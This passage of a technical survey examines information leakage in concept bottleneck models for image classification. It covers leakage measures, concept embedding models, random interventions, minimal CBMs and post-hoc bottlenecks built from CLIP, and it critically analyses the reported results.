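Several measures from 2025 compare predicted scores with true concept values in order to detect leakage. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate it as

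I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the answer. H(y | c) is the uncertainty that remains when the true concept values are known. If the photograph determines the answer, this is exactly what the concept set leaves out. The difference between the two terms is the part of that missing information that the predicted scores supply.

Makonnen and colleagues estimated the two terms by training one classifier on the true values and another on the true values and the predicted scores together. They tested the measure on artificial data in which they controlled how much information leaked. In nearly every configuration, the estimate fell as they reduced the leakage, but it was noisy in some and occasionally negative, which is impossible for a true amount of information. Estimates based on XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees,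 were the most reliable.

On the full bird set, this measure must be zero however the CBM was trained, because the true concept values already determine the species. It can't detect a "black wings" score that reveals more about the species than wing colour does. Parisini and colleagues cover this case with their concepts-task leakage score (CTL), which examines one concept at a time:

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y)).

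The score for the whole model is the average of its concepts' scores. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) measures how much more information the predicted scores for a pair of concepts give about each other than the true values do.

These scores can distinguish models that look equally good by other measures. On an artificial task with three concepts, Parisini and colleagues compared two jointly trained CBMs, both with concept and task accuracy of about 99%. When every concept was set to its true value, one kept its accuracy, while the other's accuracy was 30 percentage points below that of a label predictor trained on true values. The second model was the leakier one by both CTL and ICL. A completeness score based on task accuracy would have been almost the same for both models.

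Parisini and colleagues also trained CBMs on complete and incomplete concept sets, using five datasets and three weights for the concept loss. The incomplete set led to more leakage in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Giving the concept loss more weight was not generally enough to prevent leakage.

Espinosa Zarlenga found that incompleteness also affects interventions. Some models that stopped responding well to corrections when the set of bird concepts was incomplete did respond when it included all 112, though less strongly than an independent CBM.

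Because CTL measures each concept separately, it can miss information spread across several scores. Suppose the scores for "black wings" and "long tail" are each either 0.97 or 0.93. The two scores match for species A and differ for species B, but each value is equally common in both species. The pair of scores then determines the species, although either score alone gives no information about it. A linear layer couldn't use this pattern, but a more flexible label predictor could.

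*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* takes a more direct approach.

A 2025 paper computes a measure called LEAK by comparing two linear classifiers, one trained on the true concept values and the other on the predicted concept scores. It calculates how much better the second classifier predicts the answer with one concept, two concepts and so on, then averages the positive gaps.

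The table shows these measures for the two-species example, where every bird has the same true concept values. Only the "black wings" score leaks in the middle column, while the leak is split across both scores in the last column.

| Measure | One leaking score | Leak split across two scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness from predicted scores | 1 | 1 |
| Completeness from true values | 0 | 0 |
| I(y; ĉ given c) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
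| CTL, averaged over both concepts | 0.5 | 0 |
| LEAK | Above 0 | About 0 |

Completeness calculated from predicted scores is perfect for the leaking model in both cases. Calculating it from true values correctly shows that the concept set is inadequate, but can't detect a leak because it doesn't use the model's scores.

The sufficiency criterion in *ReCBM* (2026) has a similar weakness. The paper describes a CBM that uses relations between concepts to fill in missing ones, and it calls a subset of concepts sufficient if the subset preserves the full model's task accuracy and its F1 score for concept prediction. The search for such a subset uses the model's own predicted scores, so a subset can qualify because its scores leak information about the task label. A later step is a better check because it uses true values for the selected concepts.

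Even measures that compare scores with true values can miss a side channel. Skirzyński and colleagues calculated CTL and ICL for four kinds of CBM, using one training run of each. A standard CBM had a CTL of 0.052, and two designs with richer concept representations had CTLs of about 0.10 and 0.11. The fourth, ECBM, had a CTL of 0.002 and an ICL of zero. ECBM predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concept scores. CTL and ICL are calculated from those scores, so they don't detect the information that bypasses the concepts.

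## Concept embedding models: vectors that carry what the labels omit

A jointly trained CBM with an incomplete concept set tends to encode the missing information in the scores of the named concepts. Designers can instead represent that information separately, most simply by adding unlabelled units next to the concept scores, which makes the model a hybrid CBM. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) replaced every score with a vector.

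### Unlabelled units next to the scores

Mahinpei and colleagues included a hybrid model in their experiment with three unrelated concepts. They drew three numbers from a normal distribution and computed seven input features from them, such as a number plus its own sine. Each concept is true if its number is positive, and the answer is "yes" if at least two concepts are true. Someone who knows only two of the concepts can be certain of the answer when the two agree but has to guess in the half of cases where they differ, so the best possible accuracy is 75%.

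They trained three CBMs jointly and measured how well each unit predicted the third concept. The table gives the AUCs. The concepts are independent, so a unit that carries only its own concept should have an AUC of 0.5 on the third.

| Model | Unit for concept 1 | Unit for concept 2 | Third unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labelled concepts | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.9995 (labelled) |
| Two labelled concepts | 0.75 | 0.74 | None |
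| Two labelled concepts and a free unit | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.4 ± 0.4 (unlabelled) |

The free unit reduced leakage into the labelled units by more than half, measured against the model with all three labels. But that model also leaked, so labelling all three concepts was not enough to keep leakage out of the scores.

The free unit may be more strongly related to the concept than its AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4 suggests, although Mahinpei and colleagues conclude from that figure that the unit is unreliable. An AUC of 0 is as informative as an AUC of 1, because the unit is then always lower when the concept is present. If the 0.4 after the ± sign is a standard deviation, the AUC was typically about 0.4 away from 0.5, so the unit often predicted the concept well but sometimes in reverse. Training does not favour either direction for an unlabelled unit. The unit's AUCs for the two labelled concepts were 0.5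 ± 0.2 and 0.5 ± 0.3, which suggests that it often carried information about those as well.

They also tested concept whitening, a method that aligns each concept with one dimension of a network's features and removes the correlations between dimensions. The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was less than 4. They gave the model the concepts "is a 1" and "is a 2" but not "is a 3". Every dimension they examined still helped to predict all three concepts, which is possible because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. Whitening also measures each concept by a single number that summarises a larger array, and the rest of the array can carry other information.

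Another problem with large hybrids is that correcting their concept scores can have little effect on their answers. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found this in a hybrid with 15 unlabelled units per concept, or 1,680 units for the 112 bird concepts. The label predictor can identify the species from the unlabelled units without using the "black wings" score.

In *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, Opsahl and Antun (2024) give up on interpretability and add a connection that skips the concepts, because it raises accuracy when training images are scarce. Some post-hoc CBMs, which researchers build from already trained networks, have a similar bypass.

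### Hard concepts and a side channel

Opsahl and Antun also attacked an ordinary CBM by altering photographs in ways people can't see. For 57.4% of the bird photographs, they changed the predicted species without changing any concept prediction. The attack works because a concept's score can change without crossing the threshold between "absent" and "present", and the label predictor responds to that change.

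It would not work on the hard CBMs of Havasi and colleagues, whose label predictor receives only zeros and ones. Havasi and colleagues addressed the two causes of these models' lower accuracy separately. Their autoregressive version predicts the concepts one at a time, taking earlier values into account, so predicting "fur" can make "scales" less likely. For missing concepts, they added a side channel, which *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes as letting the label predictor use the image as well as the concepts. Like any side channel, it can also carry information about the named concepts.

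Mahinpei and colleagues found that soft concepts leak more than hard ones, although Sinha and Zhang attribute the opposite finding to them. In one experiment, they divided the space of pixel values at random and used the side on which an image fell as a meaningless concept. They then used such concepts to predict whether images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 showed an even digit. With one concept, accuracy was 55.8% using hard values and 59.2% using soft scores. With 100 concepts, it was 78.3% and 92.4%, respectively.

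Mahinpei and colleagues take the 78.3% as a sign that even hard concepts can carry more information than intended. But the hard values in this test were the true concept values, so this isn't leakage in the sense of information beyond those values. A long list of correct labels can be useful for a task even if the labels mean nothing to people.

### Two vectors for each concept

A concept embedding model (CEM) computes its answer in five steps.

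1. The backbone turns the photograph into a vector of features, h.
2. For each concept i, two small layers turn h into two vectors of length m. The vector ĉᵢ⁺ represents the concept as present, and ĉᵢ⁻ represents it as absent. Each layer is a linear map followed by a leaky ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and shrinks negative ones.
3. A scoring function turns the two vectors into a probability that the concept is present, pᵢ = σ(W[ĉᵢ⁺, ĉᵢ⁻] + b). Here σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. All concepts share the same weights W and b.
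4. The model mixes the two vectors in proportion to that probability: ĉᵢ = pᵢĉᵢ⁺ + (1 − pᵢ)ĉᵢ⁻.
5. A linear label predictor receives the mixed vectors of all the concepts, joined end to end.

Training minimises L_Y + α·L_C, where α has the same role as λ in a joint CBM. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues set α to 5 for the bird task and to 1 for their other tasks. L_C applies to the probabilities pᵢ, so the concept labels affect the vectors only through those probabilities. Any pair of vectors that produces the right probability satisfies L_C, whatever else the vectors encode.

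For birds, m was 16, so the label predictor received 1,792 numbers instead of 112. Accuracy stopped improving at around 8 to 16 numbers per concept. On the real photographs, each training pass through the data took less than 10% longer for a CEM than for an ordinary CBM.

### A correction in two dimensions

Suppose that m is 2 and that, for a photograph of a grackle, the vectors for "black wings" are ĉ⁺ = (2, 1) and ĉ⁻ = (1, 3). Let the scoring function add the numbers in ĉ⁺, subtract those in ĉ⁻, and then subtract 1.2. The result is 3 − 4 − 1.2 = −2.2, and σ(−2.2) is about 0.10. The model gives black wings a probability of only 10%, and the mixed vector is

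0.1 × (2, 1) + 0.9 × (1, 3) = (1.1, 2.8).

In this example, the label predictor gives "grackle" two points for each unit of the mixed vector's first number and "sparrow" one point for each unit of its second, and the other concepts favour neither. The totals are 2.2 for "grackle" and 2.8 for "sparrow", so the model predicts "sparrow". A birdwatcher who can see that the wings are black sets p to 1. The mixed vector becomes ĉ⁺ = (2, 1), the totals become 4 and 1, and the model now predicts "grackle".

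Correcting "black wings" in an ordinary CBM always inserts the same number, but in a CEM it inserts a vector computed from the photograph. That vector can carry information about a missing concept. In the two-species example, a CEM can give species A, with red eyes, ĉ⁺ = (3, 0) and species B, with yellow eyes, ĉ⁺ = (0, 3), while ĉ⁻ is (0, 0) for both. The scoring function above then gives both birds a probability of 0.86, so the probability doesn't distinguish their eye colours, but a linear label predictor can use the vectors to separate the species.

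If the birdwatcher confirms that the wings are black, p rises to 1, but the vectors still point in different directions. In the soft CBM, the same correction erased the information about eye colour. A CEM can therefore leak information and still respond correctly to an intervention.

### Random corrections during training

A CEM may not respond well to corrections unless it is trained with them. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore introduced RandInt, which corrects concepts at random during training. For each photograph, RandInt has a 0.25 probability of replacing each pᵢ with the true value. With 112 concepts, that averages 28 corrections per photograph. At test time, the model uses its own probabilities unless a person changes them.

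When RandInt sets "black wings" to 1, the mixture contains only ĉ⁺, so the species error updates ĉ⁺ but not ĉ⁻. The concept error still updates both vectors. CEMs trained with RandInt gained much more from corrections than those trained without it. Raising RandInt's probability slightly reduced accuracy when no concepts were corrected, and the benefit levelled off at a probability of around 0.25.

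The technique is less useful for other CBMs. On a task with missing concepts, it made them respond worse to corrections, and on a bird task it helped only a little. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this to the lack of spare capacity in an ordinary CBM's bottleneck. Replacing a concept's score with its true value also removes any information the score carried about a missing concept, so the label predictor may come to rely on that score less.

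### Accuracy with missing concepts

The CEM paper compares models on three artificial tasks and two collections of photographs. Every model uses a single linear layer as its label predictor.

XOR has two yes-or-no concepts, and the answer is "yes" if exactly one of them holds. In Trigonometry, the concepts record whether each of three hidden numbers is positive, and the answer depends on whether the sum of the first two is positive. Dot uses two random arrows in a plane. Each concept records whether one arrow points roughly the same way as a fixed reference arrow, and the answer is whether the two arrows point roughly the same way as each other.

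The bird task uses all 112 concepts. For the faces in CelebA, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues chose eight balanced attributes and made each of their 256 combinations a class. They gave the models only six of the eight attributes as concepts.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The Boolean and fuzzy CBMs are hard and soft CBMs respectively, both trained jointly. The hybrid CBM's bottleneck has as many numbers as the CEM's.

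| Task | No concepts | Boolean CBM | Fuzzy CBM | Hybrid CBM | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 99.3 | 51.3 | 51.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Trigonometry | 98.5 | 77.8 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Dot | 97.6 | 48.0 | 48.2 | 96.7 | 97.1 |
| Birds | 73.4 | 67.1 | 73.0 | 70.7 | 77.1 |
| CelebA | 26.8 | 24.2 | 25.1 | 30.2 | 30.6 |

The paper's text gives the largest gain over Boolean and fuzzy CBMs as 45 points, on Dot, but the figures in the table give 49. Part of this gain comes from the CEM's vectors supplying missing information, and part comes from their making up for the limits of the linear layer. The two concepts determine whether the random arrows lie in the same half of the plane, and if they do, they point roughly the same way three times out of four. A flexible predictor could therefore reach 75% accuracy from the true concept values. A linear layer can't, because the answer depends on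 whether the two concepts match, as in XOR.

In Trigonometry, the true concept values also allow at most 75% accuracy, because the signs of two numbers determine the sign of their sum only when they match. The fuzzy CBM reached 98.4%, so it must have leaked heavily even though it represents each concept with a single score rather than a vector.

CelebA is a cleaner test of missing concepts. If the two missing attributes were unrelated to the other six, someone who knew the six perfectly would identify the right class about a quarter of the time. The CEM's accuracy of 30.6% is 3.8 points above that of the network without concepts, though the text rounds this up to 5. Learning the six concepts seems to have improved the backbone, perhaps because there were only about 16,900 small images. But the hybrid CBM did almost as well, so the gain does not depend on giving each concept its own vectors.

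Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also trained bird-identification models on random subsets of the concepts. The accuracy of Boolean and fuzzy CBMs fell as the subsets shrank, while CEMs and hybrids lost little. With 28 of the 112 concepts, a hybrid identified 77.2% of the birds and a CEM 76.8%, compared with 77.1% for the CEM with all 112. The other three quarters of the labels therefore added almost nothing to the CEM's accuracy. This makes annotation much cheaper, but it is unclear how far the model's answers depend on the concepts at all.

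### Measuring what the vectors encode

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested what the 28-concept models had learned by using a linear classifier to predict the other 84 attributes from the models' bottlenecks. The average accuracy was 94.3% for the CEM and 91.8% for the hybrid. They conclude that the CEM's bottleneck is more interpretable.

The two models identified species about equally well, so the difference probably isn't due to better species recognition. But every bird of a species has the same labels, so a bottleneck that encodes the species also encodes all 84 attributes. The experiment shows that the CEM holds this extra information in a form that a linear classifier can use easily. Critics of leakage would count this result against the model.

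The paper also introduces a concept alignment score (CAS), because concept accuracy can't be calculated directly for a vector. For each concept, the method sorts the test examples into ρ clusters according to their vectors for that concept. It then measures how far the examples in each cluster share the same concept label. This measure, called homogeneity, is

h = 1 − H(Cᵢ | Πᵢ) / H(Cᵢ),

where Cᵢ is the true label for concept i, Πᵢ is the cluster, and H is entropy. Suppose that half of the birds have black wings, and that clustering produces two equal groups in which 80% and 20% of the birds have them. Knowing a bird's group reduces the uncertainty about its wings from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, so h is 0.28. The CAS averages h over all k concepts and over numbers of clusters from 2 up to N, the number of test examples:

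CAS = 1/(N − 2) · Σ_ρ [ (1/k) · Σᵢ h(Cᵢ, Πᵢ(ρ)) ].

To save time, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues increased the number of clusters in steps of 50. The table gives the results for three tasks as percentages.

| Task | No concepts | Boolean CBM | Fuzzy CBM | Hybrid CBM | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot | 57.3 | 93.4 | 87.9 | 72.7 | 96.0 |
| Birds | 82.1 | 81.2 | 80.8 | 83.2 | 86.1 |
| CelebA | 71.7 | 74.5 | 75.6 | 77.5 | 79.5 |

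On birds, the network without concepts has a higher CAS than both ordinary CBMs. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest this is because many attributes occur only in certain species, so clusters of the same species also share attributes. In that case, a model can raise its CAS by encoding the species in every concept's vector, which is task leakage. Species information is visible in their pictures of the vectors for "has white wings", where birds with and without white wings form two groups, each sorted by species.

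The CAS can't detect such leakage because it measures only whether the named concept is present in the vector. In the two-species example, (3, 0) and (0, 3) form two clusters, each made up entirely of birds with black wings. The comparison also puts the hybrid at a disadvantage, because the hybrid represents each concept by that concept's score together with all of the shared unlabelled units. On birds, only one of the 1,681 numbers in that representation is relevant to the concept.

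### Right and wrong corrections

On CelebA, correcting concepts helped CEMs far more than ordinary CBMs, including independently trained ones. But on the bird dataset with all 112 concepts, it helped independently trained CBMs more than CEMs. This fits the purpose of the design, since a complete concept set leaves no missing information for the vectors to carry.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also simulated experts who entered wrong values. Ordinary CBMs lost accuracy quickly, while CEMs tolerated a few mistakes. The researchers suggest that the vector for the wrong value still carries useful information about the answer. This helps when experts make mistakes, but it also means that a CEM may correctly identify a grackle after an expert has wrongly marked its wings as not black. The answer then depends partly on something other than wing colour, and the concept probabilities don't show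 what that is.

### The objection: nothing limits the vectors

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured how much information about the input the bottleneck retained during training. The amount kept rising in CEMs and hybrids, while Boolean and fuzzy CBMs tended to lose some of it. They describe this as overcoming the information bottleneck and attribute the CEM's accuracy to it. Critics distrust the CEM's explanations because the bottleneck retains this information.

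*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) extends the criticism to ordinary CBMs. The concept loss requires the representation of "black wings" to contain everything needed to predict black wings, but the representation can also contain other information, in principle even the whole photograph. In statistical terms, the loss makes the representation sufficient but not minimal.

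Their minimal CBM adds the missing requirement to the loss, so the model has to predict the representation from the concept as well as the concept from the representation. For yes-or-no concepts, the new term penalises the squared distance between a score, before its conversion to a probability, and a fixed target of 3 if the concept is present or −3 if it is absent. For example, probabilities of 0.97 and 0.93 correspond to scores of about 3.5 and 2.6. The penalty pulls both scores towards 3, and random noise added to them makes any remaining difference harder to detect.

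Almudévar and colleagues left known properties out of the concept set and measured how much information about them the representations retained beyond what the true concept values provide. They divided this by the property's total uncertainty, so 0% means that nothing leaked. In one task, the models predicted the shape of objects in MPI3D, a collection of images of objects on a robot arm, using concepts weakly related to shape. In the bird task, 12 groups of attributes served as concepts, and the researchers measured leakage of the other 15. The table gives the percentages, averaged over the omitted properties relevant to the answer.

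| Model | MPI3D: leaked information | MPI3D: task accuracy | Birds: leaked information | Birds: task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 35.0 | 100.0 | 3.8 | 77.4 |
| Ordinary CBM | 28.1 | 99.9 | 3.8 | 77.6 |
| CEM | 43.2 | 100.0 | 3.9 | 77.5 |
| Autoregressive hard CBM | 28.2 | 24.2 | 3.9 | 75.5 |
| Minimal CBM, strongest penalty | 0.0 | 24.9 | 2.4 | 73.5 |

On MPI3D, models whose label predictors can use only the concepts get about a quarter of the answers right, while the ordinary CBM and the CEM get nearly all of them right. Both must therefore be using information about the shape that the concepts don't contain. The hard CBM's leakage figure is for its scores before it converts them to zeros and ones, so its label predictor never receives the leaked information.

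The evidence that CEMs leak more than ordinary CBMs is mixed. On MPI3D and on small photographs from CIFAR-10, the CEM retained more information about omitted properties that matter for the answer. On a dataset of simple coloured shapes it retained slightly less (15.8% against 18.1%), and on birds and other animals the two were about equal. The difference is clearer for properties irrelevant to the answer, with the CEM retaining about twice as much as the CBM on both datasets that had such a property. Makonnen and colleagues likewise found that the number of dimensions in a concept representation significantly affects leakage.

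Almudévar and colleagues argue that the loss of accuracy in minimal CBMs shouldn't count against them, since it shows that the predictions rely less on unnamed properties. This is reasonable if the aim is a faithful explanation, but few people would use a model that is wrong three times out of four. On birds, the strongest penalty lowered accuracy by about four points, which some users might accept. For future work, they propose adding a variable for the relevant information that the concepts omit. The result would again be a hybrid CBM, but with an explicit penalty to keep other information out of the named concepts.

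### Leakage between concepts, and corrections that mislead

Parisini and colleagues examined the vectors of CEMs trained on five datasets. Across models, task accuracy rose and fell with the amount of information the mixed vectors carried about the answer, not with concept accuracy. They also cite the CEM paper's bird experiments, where removing up to 90% of the concepts left task accuracy essentially unchanged.

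Parisini and colleagues then increased the weight of the concept loss and the frequency of random corrections. In an ordinary CBM, a greater weight on the concept loss reduces leakage up to a point. In a CEM, leakage into the probabilities pᵢ fell, but the vectors contained more information about other concepts. They conclude that the leaked information moves from the probabilities into the vectors, so someone who checks only the probabilities would wrongly think the leakage had gone.

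This evidence doesn't fully separate leakage from correlation between the concepts themselves. If black wings and long tails usually occur together, a vector that becomes better at encoding one should also become better at predicting the other, without any leakage. Parisini and colleagues couldn't subtract the amount of information that the true concept values would give, because estimates of information are biased in a way that depends on the number of dimensions. Correlation is a much less plausible explanation on datasets whose concepts are nearly unrelated.

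They also identified a side effect of RandInt, which they call alignment leakage. Random corrections always select the vector that matches the true label, so for a bird with black wings the model is trained more to identify the species from ĉ⁺ than from ĉ⁻. If the model then wrongly gives "black wings" a probability of 0.1, the mixture is mostly ĉ⁻, which is a poor guide to this bird's species. A birdwatcher's correction replaces the mixture with ĉ⁺ and improves the prediction, but this would happen even if the label predictor made no use of wing colour.

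To measure the effect, Parisini and colleagues compared how much information about the answer the matching and non-matching vectors contained. The matching vectors contained more on the bird dataset and one artificial dataset, and the gap was larger with more frequent corrections and more weight on the concept loss. They found no such effect on the other three datasets. Where the effect occurs, a good response to interventions is weak evidence that the model uses a concept as its name suggests. Parisini and colleagues consider CEMs potentially unsuitable for high-risk uses.

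### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, one of the CEM paper's two lead authors, replied to such criticism in the 2026 defence of leakage. It calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Under the first, sufficiency, the leftover part of the representation, R, holds everything that the photograph reveals about the answer and the true concepts do not:

I(y; R | c) ≈ I(y; x | c).

The second condition, localisation, is that correcting a concept changes the part of the representation holding the information that concept contributes to the answer. A CEM can satisfy both conditions by encoding wing colour in the choice between ĉ⁺ and ĉ⁻, and eye colour in the direction of whichever vector it uses.

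Espinosa Zarlenga proves that minimising the task loss with every concept corrected achieves sufficiency, but the proof assumes localisation. The argument for localisation is less formal. Neural networks tend to find simple solutions, and it is simpler for the label predictor to use the corrected value than for the backbone to encode the same concept again elsewhere. RandInt only roughly approximates training with every concept corrected, because it almost never corrects them all at once. With 22 concepts, each corrected with a probability of 0.25, that would happen about once in 18 trillion photographs.

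The experiments support the claim that training matters. With only 22 bird concepts, neither large hybrids nor CEMs trained without RandInt responded much to corrections. Both responded well after Espinosa Zarlenga added the full-correction loss with a large weight. Adding it increased CEM training time by about 10%.

The paper also tests whether leaky models use the concepts sensibly. For each species, it compares the five largest label-predictor weights in the hybrid with 500 unlabelled units to the five largest in an independent CBM. On average, 4.31 of the five matched. Two independent CBMs trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, and a hybrid without the full-correction loss shared only 2.01 with the independent CBM.

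This is good evidence that the hybrid gives the named concepts the same relative importance. It is weaker evidence about how much the unlabelled units contribute, because 500 small weights can add up to a large effect, and a small weight can multiply a large activation. The hybrid is far more accurate than the independent CBM, so its answer must often depend on information from outside the named concepts.

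A further experiment, intended to support the defence, also shows a weakness in using interventions as a test of meaning. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with no loss on its concept predictions, but replaced the values of 22 internal units with true concept values during training. The network became responsive to corrections, but before any correction those units predicted their concepts with an average AUC of only 0.81, compared with 0.94 for the hybrid trained with concept labels. A model can therefore respond well to a corrected concept value even when it predicts that concept poorly from the photograph.

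### Corrections on unfamiliar images

All of these results come from test photographs that resemble the training photographs. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) deals with images that differ from the training data. Leakage poisoning is the damage that leaked information can do to interventions on such images.

The formula for the mixed vector shows how this can happen. Suppose a photograph is so grainy that the backbone computes unusual features from it. The vectors ĉ⁺ and ĉ⁻ come from those features, so both may be distorted. A birdwatcher who sets "black wings" to 1 selects ĉ⁺ but doesn't change it. Even if the birdwatcher corrects every concept, the label predictor still uses vectors computed from the grainy photograph, so the corrections leave any distortion in place for the same reason that they leave information about eye colour in place.

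The proposed remedy, MixCEM, explicitly splits each representation into a part for the concept and a residual part for leaked information. Its training also includes a loss similar to the full-correction loss. Espinosa Zarlenga's 2026 paper accepts that changes in the data can severely weaken the response to corrections, but treats such safety concerns as general problems of neural networks and does not try to rebut them. However, this failure is specific to models that leak. In a hard CBM without a side channel, correcting every concept stops the photograph from affecting the answer, however grainy the photograph is.

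## Post-hoc bottlenecks: concepts borrowed from other datasets

A concept embedding model can keep its accuracy with fewer concepts, but someone still has to label those concepts in the training photographs. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) dropped that requirement in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. They leave the backbone of a pretrained network unchanged and learn each concept from a small set of labelled images, which can come from a different dataset.

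Koh and colleagues found that linear probes trained to read concepts from an already trained network predicted them less accurately than their CBMs did. They also pointed out that a probe doesn't allow interventions, because nobody knows how to alter the network's activations so that only one concept changes. A post-hoc CBM makes interventions possible by replacing the network's last layer with one that receives only concept scores.

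### From example images to a direction

To add the concept "stripes", Yuksekgonul and colleagues compute the backbone's feature vectors, called embeddings, for 50 images with stripes and 50 without. They then train a linear support vector machine, which finds the flat boundary that separates the two groups with the widest possible margin. The vector perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards the striped images, is the concept activation vector (CAV) for "stripes".

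For an image x with embedding f(x), the score for concept i is

s_i = ⟨f(x), c_i⟩ / ‖c_i‖²,

where c_i is the concept's vector, ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product and ‖c_i‖ is the vector's length. If f(x) is (3, 1) and c_i is (2, 0), the score is 6/4 = 1.5. Scores can be negative or well above 1, so they aren't probabilities. Nothing rounds them to "present" or "absent" either, so they can leak in the same way as the scores of a soft CBM.

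A sparse linear layer then learns the task from the scores. With k concepts and K classes, training minimises

L_Y + (λ / kK) · [α Σ|w| + (1 − α) Σw²],

where w stands for the layer's weights, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α is 0.99. The penalty on absolute values pushes many weights to exactly zero, which shortens the list of concepts that matter for each class. These weights and a constant for each class are the only parts of the model that learn from the task labels.

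For everyday photographs, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used 170 concepts from Broden. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes Broden as a combination of four datasets with labels for more than 1,190 objects, parts, colours, scenes and textures. For skin lesions, Yuksekgonul and colleagues took eight concepts from Derm7pt, including "blue-whitish veil", which dermatologists treat as a sign of melanoma. The bird experiment doesn't test borrowing, because its 112 concepts came from the bird training photographs themselves.

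### Directions from text

If the backbone is CLIP's image encoder, even the 100 example images are unnecessary, because CLIP's text embedding of "stripes" can serve as the direction. Yuksekgonul and colleagues got their concept phrases from ConceptNet, an open database of everyday facts, by looking up each class's parts, properties, materials and broader categories. For "cat", the results include whiskers and sharp claws.

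This method removes the work of choosing and labelling concepts, but someone still has to check the scores. In a model for CIFAR-100, a dataset of 32-pixel-wide photographs in 100 classes, the concepts with the largest weights for "rose" were "flower", "thorns" and "red". Thorns would rarely be visible at that size, so the "thorns" score is probably high because CLIP's embedding of the word lies close to its embeddings of roses.

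CLIP is also less reliable for specialised concepts such as "blue-whitish veil", so the skin-lesion models used labelled images.

### A residual for what the concepts omit

Eight concepts may not describe everything relevant about a skin lesion. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore built a hybrid version, PCBM-h, which computes the total for each class as

g(s(x)) + r(f(x)).

Here g is the sparse layer, and the residual predictor r is another linear layer that receives the full embedding. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* trains g first and then freezes it, so r learns to correct g's errors. Removing r recovers the concept-only model exactly.

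Suppose a positive total means "malignant". The concepts contribute −0.4 and the residual contributes +1.0, so the model predicts "malignant", although the concepts alone would give "benign". A doctor can trace the −0.4 to individual concepts, such as a low score for "irregular streaks", but can't break down the +1.0 in the same way. If the doctor raises the score for irregular streaks, only the concepts' contribution changes. The residual's contribution stays the same because it is computed from the original embedding, which may also encode information about streaks.

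Correcting a single concept score is awkward even without the residual, because no fixed value means that the concept is present. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested changing the weights, which affects every image, but did not test correcting individual scores.

### Accuracy with and without the residual

The table shows accuracy for CIFAR and birds, mean average precision (a ranking measure) for COCO-Stuff, and AUC for the two skin-lesion datasets, HAM10000 and ISIC, all as percentages. The COCO-Stuff task is to recognise 20 kinds of object in everyday scenes that often appear with something else, such as wine glasses on dining tables.

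| Task | Concepts | Original network | Concepts only | With residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 170 from Broden | 88.8 | 77.7 | 87.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 206 from text | 88.8 | 83.3 | 87.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 170 from Broden | 70.1 | 52.0 | 68.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 527 from text | 70.1 | 60.0 | 69.1 |
| COCO-Stuff | Broden | 77.0 | 74.1 | 76.8 |
| COCO-Stuff | 822 from text | 77.0 | 75.5 | 76.9 |
| Birds | 112 from the bird photographs | 61.2 | 58.8 | 61.0 |
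| HAM10000 | 8 from Derm7pt | 96.3 | 94.7 | 96.2 |
| ISIC | 8 from Derm7pt | 82.1 | 73.6 | 80.1 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues write that a model using eight concepts matches the original network on both skin-lesion datasets. This is nearly true on HAM10000, but on ISIC the concept-only model is 8.5 points worse. The difference may arise because the backbone was trained to separate benign from malignant lesions on HAM10000, while ISIC is a different collection. The backbone's embeddings of HAM10000 images probably encode the diagnosis so strongly that many directions would predict it, regardless of the concepts they are named after. The hybrid's result on ISIC is also uncertain, with a standard error of 5.6 points over ten runs.

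The completeness score from Yeh and colleagues applies more naturally here than it did to the bird CBMs, because the concept-only model and the original network share a backbone. On CIFAR-100, the score is about 0.74 for the Broden concepts and 0.85 for the concepts from text. The text list has three times as many directions, which can raise accuracy whatever they are named, so its higher score doesn't establish that it describes the classes better. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), a later post-hoc method that takes its concepts from the backbone's own representations, accuracy rose with the number of concepts and nearly levelled off at 300.

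People struggle to use large sets of concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 participants to identify concepts in images, and the share they recognised fell from 72% with eight concepts to 57% with 32. Most participants wanted no more than 32 concepts.

The residual recovers most of the lost accuracy, but the concepts don't explain the answers it changes. With Broden concepts on CIFAR-100, the residual raises accuracy from 52% to 68%. The concepts alone would therefore have got at least 16 of every 68 correct answers wrong, or nearly a quarter.

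Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that, on both CIFAR datasets, the residual mostly changed an answer when the concept-only model had low confidence and was likely to be wrong. This is reassuring about the confident predictions, though nothing in training enforces it. They acknowledge that the residual may dominate when the concepts are inadequate, and suggest limiting it explicitly in future work. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) counts PCBM-h among the CBMs with side channels and argues that such channels undermine interpretability.

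### The saving in labels

Labelling k concepts in n training images takes n × k judgements. Learning the concept directions takes 100 × k judgements, which is fewer by a factor of n/100 for any k.

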